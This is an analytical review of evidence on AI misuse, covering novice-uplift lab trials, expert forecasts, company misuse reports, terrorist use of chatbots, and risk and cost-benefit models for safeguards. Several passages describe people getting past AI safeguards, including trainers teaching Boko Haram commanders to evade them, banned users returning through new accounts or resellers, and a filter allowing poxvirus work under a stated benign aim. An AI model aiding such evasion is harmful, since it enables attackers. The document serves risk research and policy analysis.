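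Bad luck could explain why fewer people without AI completed the tasks than forecast, but it cannot explain the shortfall among people with AI. If novices without AI had a 12% chance of completing the tasks, five or fewer of the 76 would have done so about 9% of the time. If those with AI had a 27% chance, the probability of four or fewer successes among the 77 would have been about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been only about one in 280.

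The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. Perhaps people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists expected AI to raise the success rate from 30% to 40%, an increase of a third, which is almost exactly the relative increase in core-task success that Hong and colleagues estimated from all the data pooled. The superforecasters were much closer on the success rates, but they expected AI to double the rate. With only 17 virologists, though, their median forecast could easily have been different, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about which kind of expertise produces the best forecasts.

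Experts had made the opposite mistake about test scores, underestimating how soon AI would do well. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, and many of its questions include images. Expert virologists score about 22% on average on questions matched to their own specialities. In an earlier survey, most experts predicted that AI would not match a team of expert virologists on the test until after 2030. It had already done so by early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists who had taken the test.

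Experts expected AI to reach the test result more than five years later than it did, and they greatly overestimated its practical help a few months later. Neither error shows that they generally exaggerate or play down the danger. An expert who tried to correct for underestimating AI's test scores might well have raised their forecast for the laboratory trial, making that forecast less accurate.

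After learning the results, forecasters predicted what a repeat of the trial would find. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. For 2026, half of them answered between 6% and 7.5%. They probably agreed so closely largely because they had just read the trial's 5.2% result, which is itself uncertain. If AI's practical help grows as quickly as its test scores did, these forecasts will be too low.

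### Why a high test score may not help a novice

Experts usually write the test questions, so the questions use the right terms and include the details that matter. A novice may not know which details to include, and may spend a week on a model's mistake that an expert might notice. Anthropic observed the same pattern among people testing Mythos 5.1. Those who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward.

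In the Active Site trial, people who used the models heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture than those who used them less. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of unhealthy cells can be easier to interpret than a beginner's description. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because hand movements are easier to learn by watching someone do them. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to think the models were less helpful, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

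The number of steps matters too. A test gives credit for each correct answer, but the trial's main result counted only people who completed all three tasks. AI's help with the cells could do little to improve that result unless it also helped with the DNA and the virus.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found from the transcripts and laboratory notebooks that many novices failed the DNA task because they used the wrong pieces of DNA. The task had first seemed to show that they lacked tacit knowledge, because the trial recorded 56 of the 60 AI users who asked for materials as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 produced the correct rings. Many had in fact requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method to join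 them. Of the 29 who still had a chance of succeeding, 12 (41%) did.

Much of the failure therefore came before the laboratory work, in a step that people can do entirely on a computer, and the models had often given incorrect advice about it. If all 60 had used the right pieces and method and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did, though they would still have had to produce the virus. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful in the laboratory.

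Rodriguez and colleagues work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and at RAND. Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people treat very different skills as one obstacle. They estimate that a beginner needs days with supervision, or weeks without it, to learn basic techniques such as measuring small volumes of liquid. Learning to follow a whole procedure takes weeks to months, and only learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the simplest ways of misusing biology need only the basic skills.

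The trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because scientists normally learn it from a mentor, but most people in both groups taught themselves. But even with free materials and a simplified version of the work, more than nine in ten participants had not completed the core tasks after eight weeks. Some might have succeeded with a few more months, though the trial cannot show how many.

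### How soon do the results go out of date?

The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and the results appeared six months later. Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, notes in an article for the AI-testing organisation METR that four new frontier models came out while it was running. By December 2026, most of the models participants had used were at least a year and a half old.

The trial's estimate of how well novices do with only the internet should remain useful for years. Its estimate of what AI adds may not, especially where it depended on errors that newer models avoid. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes in the transcripts and handle badly written questions better. Both improvements would help novices in particular, but it's unclear how much, because novices still have to follow the advice correctly.

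Tests can keep up with new model releases, but many no longer distinguish between the models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most of the published multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology. The virology test was an exception, but the latest Claude models all score between 55% and 59% on it. They may be equally useful to a novice, or the test may not measure what has improved.

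Newer tests come closer to laboratory work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) measures whether AI agents can complete biology tasks that also require software skills, and the leading models match or exceed experts. In one physical check, a model wrote a procedure for joining DNA and ran it successfully on a liquid-handling robot. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a test of 100 routine tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. OpenAI's newer model did better than its predecessor but still fell short in some areas. These tests can't replace a trial because they don't include novices.

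Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months and using it to check what results on the faster tests mean. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as creating a large biology test. Most of that went on the fixed costs of recruiting people and setting up, so adding another model costs little. Finding staff was harder than finding the money, since the work took four people more than a year. A new trial would still lag behind the newest models, so Righetti thinks developers should have safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed.

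Automated laboratories could make the 2025 result obsolete even if AI advice does not improve. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and run the equipment. Human experts built it, prepare its chemicals and deal with some breakdowns. Its demonstrations used DNA and related molecules, not living cells, and the published experiments did not test whether a novice could use it for anything dangerous. But someone with access to such a laboratory would need less of the manual skill that the Active Site participants spent eight weeks trying to acquire, and a model's test score might then be a better guide to what that person could do.

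## What have malicious users been found doing with AI?

Much of the evidence on how many people want to use AI for harm, and what they do with it, comes from AI companies, which can examine suspicious conversations and ban the users. Trials can't provide this evidence because they measure how much AI helps people with tasks that researchers assign.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It has seven categories: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation, in which rival companies secretly train their own models on Claude's answers. Distillation mainly harms Anthropic's business, although the company argues the copies lack its safeguards. The table gives one case from each of the other six categories.

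| Kind of harm | What the users did | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | One French-speaking activist attacked European parties, media and think tanks | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Fraud | A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps with 4,700 AI characters posing as people | At least 25,000 people talked to them in two weeks |
| Influence | A French advertising agency published 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little sign of real readers |
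| Surveillance | An Iranian user wrote spyware aimed at people in Iran | Anthropic saw only building and testing |
| Conventional weapons | A group in Yemen wrote guidance software for a rocket | One test firing, which apparently failed |
| Biology | A researcher planned experiments on bird flu in mammals | Plan at an early stage, no known harm |

The results are clearest for cyber operations, because Claude often carried out part of the break-in and Anthropic could see it succeed. Anthropic knows much less about what happens outside its own systems. For example, it inferred that the rocket test had failed because the users came back within hours to ask why.

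### Cyber operations

The attackers ranged from spies to a single activist. A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic links to the group known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware, and rewrote any that was detected. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data for ransom, used one stolen access token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

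Anthropic says that a year earlier such campaigns would have needed many skilled people. That is plausible, but there is no similar group without AI for comparison, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. The activist, who worked alone, is better evidence. This person also built a search engine for tens of millions of stolen records, so that anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement.

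None of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. According to Anthropic, AI reduced the labour and skill each campaign required but left the potential payoff much the same. That would increase expected losses more by raising the number of attackers and attempts than by raising the loss from each success. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person still directed every step.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds of the users had developed malware with AI. Only 54 had used AI to move through a network they had already broken into. The researchers gave each user a risk score, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

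They concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Suppose there are 2,000 low-risk attackers and 1,000 higher-risk ones in each half-year. If Anthropic first catches 10% of each group, a third of those it catches are higher-risk. If it then catches 25% of the higher-risk attackers and still 10% of the low-risk ones, the share rises to 56%, although the attackers have not changed. Detection would have to improve a lot to explain the whole rise, but it could easily explain some of it. The score also depends partly on how well the model can help with a request, so it could rise as models improve even if attackers do no more damage.

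Guru and colleagues also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing. They may well be right, but a rising share of a sample can't show that, and they chose the accounts in this sample for having enough detail to classify.

### The five biology cases

All five biology cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic says it does "not assert that they intended harm". One group asked for help with a grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Another researcher was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. A third user had Claude draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical aims.

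Research like this can lead to vaccines and drugs or to weapons. Anthropic was suspicious partly because the users hid their locations or went through unauthorised resellers. But the company doesn't offer Claude in the regions concerned, so an innocent scientist there would have had to do the same. It is more suspicious that the chikungunya work was to take place at a military institute, and that one toxin researcher told Claude to keep the substances vague in progress reports. Even so, a government may also keep defensive research secret.

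These scientists received different amounts of help. Anthropic's filters blocked the original chikungunya requests, though Claude later helped edit some of the group's research papers. The bird flu researcher could use only two older, weaker models, and Anthropic describes their help as mainly clerical. A newer model contributed much more to the poxvirus application, including its central hypothesis and experimental design. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

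Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic does not take the five cases as evidence that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent. The cases also provide little evidence about novices like those in the Active Site trial, because the users involved already had training and often laboratories. That makes them more like Bruce Ivins, the government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, than like Aum Shinrikyo.

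### Boko Haram's AI units

AI companies see what users type but rarely what they do afterwards. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, instead interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. Her study challenged the common view that jihadists use AI mostly for propaganda, and HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes it in detail.

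The former members said that both of the group's factions had set up AI units, which used ChatGPT, Claude and at least four other tools. The units asked about explosives, captured weapons and tactics, and reviewed attacks afterwards. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and passed their questions up to commanders. Foreign trainers, some linked to the Islamic State, taught selected commanders how to get round the tools' safeguards. If a company blocked an account, the unit moved to another.

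Interviewees said AI had made bombs more powerful and attacks better coordinated. One recalled that the group had sent 200 fighters on an attack and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that 20 could sometimes be enough. Those losses gave the group good reason to change its tactics even without AI, and Juelich does not claim to measure how much AI helped.

These are recollections, and former members may exaggerate or misremember. But members of rival factions gave similar accounts, which makes them somewhat more credible. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, also told France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. The interviews ended in mid-2025, so they don't show how the group would fare against newer safeguards or what it could do with newer models. Some former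 members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the group's known use of AI was for conventional attacks.

### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

Police described the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. Indian investigators reportedly say that the main suspect in a bombing in Delhi that November used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a weapon. By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks extremists' use of technology, had recorded more than 30 public cases of AI assisting in terrorism or other mass violence. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention body, reports that these cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

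The 70 deaths include people whom the attackers might have killed without AI, so the figure doesn't measure how many deaths AI caused. A chatbot may also appear in a case without having contributed much. The man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to make pictures of burning cities and had asked it about legal responsibility for a fire, according to DW, but neither would have helped him start one.

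Small Wars Journal (2025) noted a rise during 2025 in attackers and plotters who used AI to prepare. Some rise was inevitable as chatbots became popular. If the share of the public using them grows from 5% to 50%, and attackers adopt them at the same rate, ten times as many attackers will have consulted one with no change in the number of attacks. It would be more informative to compare plotters who used a chatbot with similar plotters who didn't, and see which group got further.

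In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, but not to revolutionise terrorism. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and groups keep using them because they are cheap and reliable. AI can find and organise information faster, but much of that information was already online. Many attacks fail because the attacker panics or bungles the logistics, and a chatbot can only partly remedy that. Byman and Subrahmanian also quote other scholars, who judge that claims about AI and terrorism often rest on "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use".

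Juelich's interviews weaken that last criticism, because they describe actual use of AI by an organised group over several years. But they also fit the prediction of gradual improvement quite well. Boko Haram was making bombs and raiding towns long before it had AI, and its former members described using AI to do these things better.

### Should conventional attacks get as much attention as CBRN?

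If AI mainly improves ordinary attacks, developers may be guarding against the wrong danger. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, by Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as about as important as CBRN attacks. Brobst imagines militants who capture a Russian machine gun and use AI to translate the manual. Juelich's interviewees said their units used AI in a similar way, to identify seized military equipment.

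Conventional terrorism is far more common, as Brobst says, but how much attention it deserves also depends on how many deaths AI could add. If it kills 10,000 people a year worldwide and AI makes it 10% deadlier, that would mean 1,000 more deaths a year, compared with about 12,000 in Righetti's scenario for engineered viruses. A developer who believes Righetti's estimate should still put biology first, but one who thinks it is twenty times too high should worry more about bombs and guns.

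Brobst wants tighter limits on translating weapons manuals and designing spare parts, but these limits could also obstruct soldiers, collectors and historians. Companies have already done some of what he asks. Anthropic recently added filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development, and it found the Yemeni rocket group through its own investigations.

### What the companies can't see

Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. They show what attackers can do with AI, but not how often they do it. The 832 banned accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. Calculating a rate would require the total, and some idea of how many attackers escaped notice. The number of accounts also doesn't show how many people were involved. The account that produced the poxvirus application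 belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, while the dating-app studio used many accounts.

A dangerous request shows at most what someone wanted to do. They may be unable to do it, as most would-be users of biological weapons have been. If a company blocks 100 people who ask for help with a weapon, and only one of them would have succeeded with its help, it has prevented at most one attack, and none if that person gets the same help elsewhere. The chikungunya researchers' supplier regained access to Claude within days of being banned, and used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

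Detecting misuse also doesn't prevent harm unless somebody acts on it. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a shooter who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan an attack. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the local police about the potential threat, but the company did not do so.

Companies can see the least when people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what, and can withdraw it. Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, which tested 27 leading models with almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist uses. About a third of the answers would have given an attacker usable help, and open models with their safety controls removed complied with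 almost every request. Some users Anthropic caught also had other tools. A Chinese military researcher ran a private model alongside Claude, and the Yemeni group had built simulation software that worked offline.

The published cases therefore probably exaggerate how serious typical misuse is and understate how much of it there is. Nobody knows the size of either error, so we cannot assume that they cancel out.

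### Can anyone check the claims?

After Anthropic's September report, Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quoted a user of X who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". American officials met the same doubts when they hinted at terrorist plots they could not disclose. Anthropic also has an interest in the report's conclusions. The report's biology section ends by recommending that companies offer their strongest models for such work only to approved users, and critics accuse AI companies of spreading alarm to show how powerful their products are.

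Outsiders have confirmed parts of the report. Microsoft had already described how the Russian spies attacked guests on hotel networks. Investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. For several cyber cases, Anthropic published technical details that other security teams can look for in their own records.

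The biology cases are much harder to check. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, because identifying people who may be innocent could put them in danger. This is a good reason, but withholding the names leaves the public relying on the company's judgement in the cases where the evidence is most ambiguous. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya group with government authorities and other AI companies, which could say whether they agree without naming anyone.

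### Which harms have a base rate?

Fraud and computer break-ins were common long before AI, so analysts can estimate a base rate from years of police, bank and insurance records. These records seldom show whether the criminal used AI, because a theft with a stolen password looks much the same either way. But a large effect should appear in the totals. If a country normally has 10,000 reported break-ins a year and AI adds 20%, there will be 2,000 more, about twenty times the variation that chance would usually produce. Analysts would still have to rule out other causes, such as better reporting.

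The 30 or so attacks and plots involving AI are too few and varied to show whether AI has changed the base rate of conventional terrorism.

No mass-casualty biological attack using AI is known to have happened, so there is no base rate for such attacks. Anthropic's five cases don't provide one, because none was an attack and the company couldn't establish what the research was for. Waiting for more data won't help much either, because even if AI raised the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic to 1%, as in Righetti's scenario, there would still be a 90% chance of none in ten years.

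## What do numerical estimates of AI misuse risk say, and when would safeguards repay their cost?

There have been no AI-enabled epidemics to count, so researchers have asked experts how likely one is, or multiplied together estimates for each step that would lead to one. The results differ by a factor of hundreds, but a cheap safeguard that works would repay its cost over much of that range.

### What the experts said

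The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. The institute also asked how that chance would change if AI reached various abilities by early 2026. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert estimate rose to 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers.

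OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists, so the experts' answers, taken literally, imply a risk of about 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a different panel of 77 people later in 2025, before they knew the results of the Active Site laboratory trial, the median estimate was again 0.3%. People imagining an AI that beats virologists on a test may picture a more capable system than the one that did it.

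Another answer suggests that these conditional forecasts are rough. The experts gave a median of 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. That is lower than their figure for an AI that scored well on a test, though an AI that could help so many people make the virus would surely be much more dangerous.

The experts expected precautions to help a great deal. In the influenza scenario, precautions cut their median estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about 90% of the rise. This assumed that developers kept their best models closed and guarded them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety rules), and that the major economies made DNA suppliers check customers and orders. Because the 0.4% assumes all these measures, it doesn't show how much the AI safeguards would achieve without the DNA checks.

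Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. Parry and colleagues report that in the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Their definition of "human-caused" also includes accidents such as laboratory leaks, so only part of the 0.3% reflects deliberate misuse, and only part of that involves AI.

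Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after learning that AI had given novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had by then seen one another's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had answered independently.

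Forecasters have disagreed this widely before. In a 2022 tournament that Bridget Williams describes, seven experts on biological risk gave a median chance of 1% that disease would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The median among 77 superforecasters was 0.012%, about 80 times lower. The organisers had recruited some of the experts through groups that work on human extinction, so these experts were probably more worried than most people in their field. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular dangers, such as bioweapons and laboratory leaks. The mismatch may have arisen because some forecasters never connected their overall estimate with their estimates of particular dangers.

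### Righetti's model, group by group

Righetti's GovAI model makes that connection explicit. It covers attacks by up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and counts an epidemic only if it kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out larger groups like Aum Shinrikyo, government programmes, anthrax and accidents. For each of three groups of people, it calculates

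*yearly probability = number of people × share able to make the virus × share who would also succeed outside a laboratory × share who try each year × chance that the virus spreads*

In the AI scenario, a future system passes two tests. In a three-month trial, the share of science graduates who can make influenza rises by ten percentage points when they use the system. It also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Arrows in the table show the inputs that change in this scenario, and the last column gives Righetti's rating of the evidence.

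| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| Able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | Low |
| Would also succeed outside a laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% | Medium |
| Try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | Low |
| Virus spreads | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
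| **Yearly probability** | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% | |

Added up, the bottom row gives 0.16% without AI and 1.14% with it, close to the published 0.15% and 1.05%.

The third row appears to show success rates, although Righetti's results tables label it as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". A more detailed table gives almost the same numbers as rates of success. Treating them as success rates gives about 1.1 million capable people in the AI scenario, close to the published 981,000, while treating them as failure rates gives 3.1 million and a yearly risk of 2.7%, far above the published figure. If the label were right, trained biologists would also be caught or stopped more often than novices, which contradicts the text.

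The numbers of people are the most reliable inputs. Righetti started from US statistics on degrees and wealth, counted the people who could afford at least $10,000 of equipment, and scaled that count up to the whole world.

He had much less evidence on the share who could make a virus. He found no public laboratory study of novices, so he relied mainly on surveys and interviews, in which experts disagreed strongly. Success depends heavily on persistence. He assumes that 32% of people who spend a month on such a project would carry on for three months and only 8% for a year, a pattern he checked against data on bomb plots, dieting and gym membership. According to the survey, 63% of the graduates who succeed without AI would have worked at it for at least a year. AI would therefore have to speed up the work enormously to help the typical novice, who gives up within months.

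Active Site's trial has since provided some direct evidence. Even the top of its confidence interval is a gain of only about 11 percentage points, on tasks easier than making influenza, so the models of mid-2025 probably did not reach the threshold in the AI scenario. The trial does not show whether the models of late 2026 do.

Righetti estimated the chance of success outside the laboratory, which includes getting materials and avoiding the police, by comparing past attempts to obtain CBRN weapons, attempts to assassinate presidents, and elaborate robberies. He writes that he raised the figure for novices to 50%, because anyone who had managed the laboratory work would be unusually able, but his table has 26%. Using 50% would raise the total in the AI scenario to almost 2%.

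The 20% chance that the virus spreads is rounded up from 16%, the product of three judgements: a 40% chance that known designs could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable one, and an 80% chance that it takes off. The forecasters he surveyed were divided into two groups on whether a suitable design exists, so an average of their answers would have matched almost nobody's view.

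### How many people would try?

The most uncertain input is the number of people who would attempt an attack, for which Righetti gives a hundredfold range. For science graduates, past cases of CBRN terrorism suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. He also gets roughly 0.1 by supposing that attempts might be about as common as plots to kill American presidents. His estimate of 0.03 lies between the two, but neither comparison is a close match.

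An appendix to the same report puts the chance that a given person would seriously pursue such an attack at one in a billion a year, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The main model's figure for science graduates, one in 33 million, is above that range. If the appendix is right about everyone without a biology PhD, and AI still doubles the number who try, the risk rises only from 0.12% to 0.28%, and nearly all of it comes from people with biology PhDs.

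The recorded cases may be an undercount. The United States has had about eight publicly known ricin incidents this century, roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin. If plots to start an epidemic are equally under-reported, the main model's figure is reasonable. Governments may have secret records that would narrow the range.

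Righetti also assumes that people without PhDs would be twice as likely to try if AI gave them a better chance of success. This assumption accounts for nearly half of the increase in the AI scenario, where the total would be 0.69% without it instead of 1.14%. It is plausible, since would-be attackers do prefer weapons that work, but the laboratory trials cannot test it.

AI also changes which group accounts for most of the risk. Without AI, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of it, although there are few of them. In the AI scenario, science graduates account for 60%. This shift happens only because several inputs change together. When Righetti raises only the graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year.

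Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, made their own estimates with the model. Their medians were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, though some of their ranges for individual inputs didn't overlap. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's numbers before giving their own, and Righetti had drawn on the 2025 survey for several inputs. The similar totals should therefore not count as independent confirmations.

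### From probabilities to dollars

Righetti based his average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic mostly on natural pandemics. Much of that average comes from a small chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people. Without such extreme cases, the studies he compares imply an average of 400,000 to 1.1 million deaths.

His headline rise from 2,000 to 14,000 deaths a year uses the simulation's median results. Expected loss is the mean, which the worst outcomes pull upwards. Multiplying the table's totals by 2.5 million gives about 4,000 and 28,000 deaths a year, twice the published figures. Using the median therefore makes his headline estimate more conservative, even if some of the inputs are too high.

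Righetti values each of the 12,000 extra deaths at $8.75 million, in line with American practice, for a total loss of about $105 billion a year. He accepts that lower values are defensible because most of the victims would live in poorer countries. At $3 million per death, one of the alternatives he lists, the loss is $36 billion a year. If AI could also help people find more dangerous viruses, he estimates 50,000 extra deaths a year, a loss of about $440 billion at $8.75 million per death.

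### A precise answer from a bad input

Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, show how badly a risk estimate can go wrong when it assumes the wrong number of attempts. They tested a small open-weight AI model with weakened safeguards and calculated that its instructions for sarin would lead to 568 casualties a year. That figure combines a 0.82% chance of success, an average of 2,315 casualties per sarin attack, and 30 attempts a year.

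Kim and Potluri's figure of 30 attempts a year is the number of mass murders in 2017, so they in effect assume that every mass murderer would switch to sarin. With one attempt every ten years, their estimate would be about two casualties a year. The average per attack is also too high for this purpose. It comes from five attacks that killed at least 1,875 people, and since Aum's sarin killed only 20, most of those deaths must have come from attacks by governments. Kim and Potluri say that their scores are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but the number of attempts alone could be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

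Other papers avoid this mistake by not putting a number on the expected harm. For biology, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* works out only the chance that an attempt succeeds, and gives no values for the number of attempts or the harm. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses words instead, and concludes that more wars between smaller powers are "likely or probable" to increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. Leaving the number out is more honest than making one up, but readers then can't compare the expected harm with the cost of a safeguard.

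### Nine models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks should be easier to model because they happen every day. Murray and colleagues published nine models in December 2025, covering attacks from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of the nine, late-2025 AI increased the expected losses. In some models this was mainly because AI brought in more attackers, and in others because it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

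Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates, far more than they could ask people to make. Of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they approached, nine took part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The remaining estimates came from an AI model simulating five imaginary experts.

In the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound when a model multiplies its inputs. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. In some cases, the increase in total risk calculated from the human experts' estimates was more than ten times the increase calculated from the simulated experts' estimates.

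AI reduced the estimated losses in two of the models, which covered espionage by top-level states and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But some of the apparent benefit comes from the method. The experts gave narrower ranges than they had started with, which cut off the rare, very costly attacks and lowered the average.

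Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The models are still useful for showing where experts disagree. Unlike estimates of epidemics, the models' forecasts can also be checked against actual losses within a year or two.

### Could insurers do better?

All these models cover only attacks that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to identify more. One team would write detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would separately estimate how likely and how costly each one is. Both groups would repeat this regularly.

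The idea comes from terrorism insurance. An American law requires insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks, such as a car bomb in Atlanta that scatters radioactive caesium, but not how likely those attacks are. Carpenter and colleagues want the underwriters to estimate probability as well as losses.

It is sensible to have different people write the scenarios and estimate their likelihood, because someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story will tend to believe it. This separation might have helped with the Department of Homeland Security's Providence model, which left out the likelihood of an attack. But insurers price ordinary risks well partly because they can use claims to correct their mistakes, and they would have no claims to correct their estimates of an AI catastrophe. A longer list of scenarios can also inflate the total risk. If a team writes 100 scenarios and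 the estimators give each a 0.1% chance per year because they are reluctant to go lower, the combined risk comes to about 10% a year.

### When does a safeguard pay for itself?

A government or company may be able to decide on a safeguard without settling these arguments. The break-even formula that Mueller and Stewart used for homeland security can be solved for a yearly probability:

*p = C / (L × r)*

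Here *C* is the yearly cost of the safeguard, *L* is the loss from one epidemic, and *r* is the share of the AI-related risk that the safeguard removes. The result, *p*, is the yearly probability of an AI-enabled epidemic at which the safeguard just pays for itself.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and removes 10% of the risk. With 2.5 million deaths at $8.75 million each, the loss is about $22 trillion, so

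*p = $1 billion / ($22 trillion × 0.1) ≈ 0.05%*

or one epidemic every 2,200 years. The threshold is so low because the loss is about 110 times what Mueller and Stewart assume for September 11.

The 10% figure is only an illustration. It would be correct, for example, if a filter stopped 40% of would-be attackers and three-quarters of them then switched to an unguarded model that was just as good.

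The next table compares the break-even probability with the estimates. It includes only the risk that AI adds, because a safeguard on an AI model cannot prevent an attack that doesn't use AI.

| Estimate | Yearly probability added by AI | Yearly benefit of removing 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey, if AI matches the virologists | 1.2% | $26 billion |
| Righetti's AI scenario | 0.9% | $20 billion |
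| Righetti's reviewers | 0.5% | $11 billion |
| Break-even | 0.05% | $1 billion |
| A hundredth of Righetti's estimate | 0.009% | $0.2 billion |

The safeguard returns about twenty times its cost if Righetti's estimate is right, and a fifth of its cost if his estimate is a hundred times too high. The forecasters' latest median of 0.2% is not directly comparable with the figures in the table, because it includes accidents and attacks without AI. The safeguard would break even on that estimate if AI-assisted misuse made up about a quarter of the total risk.

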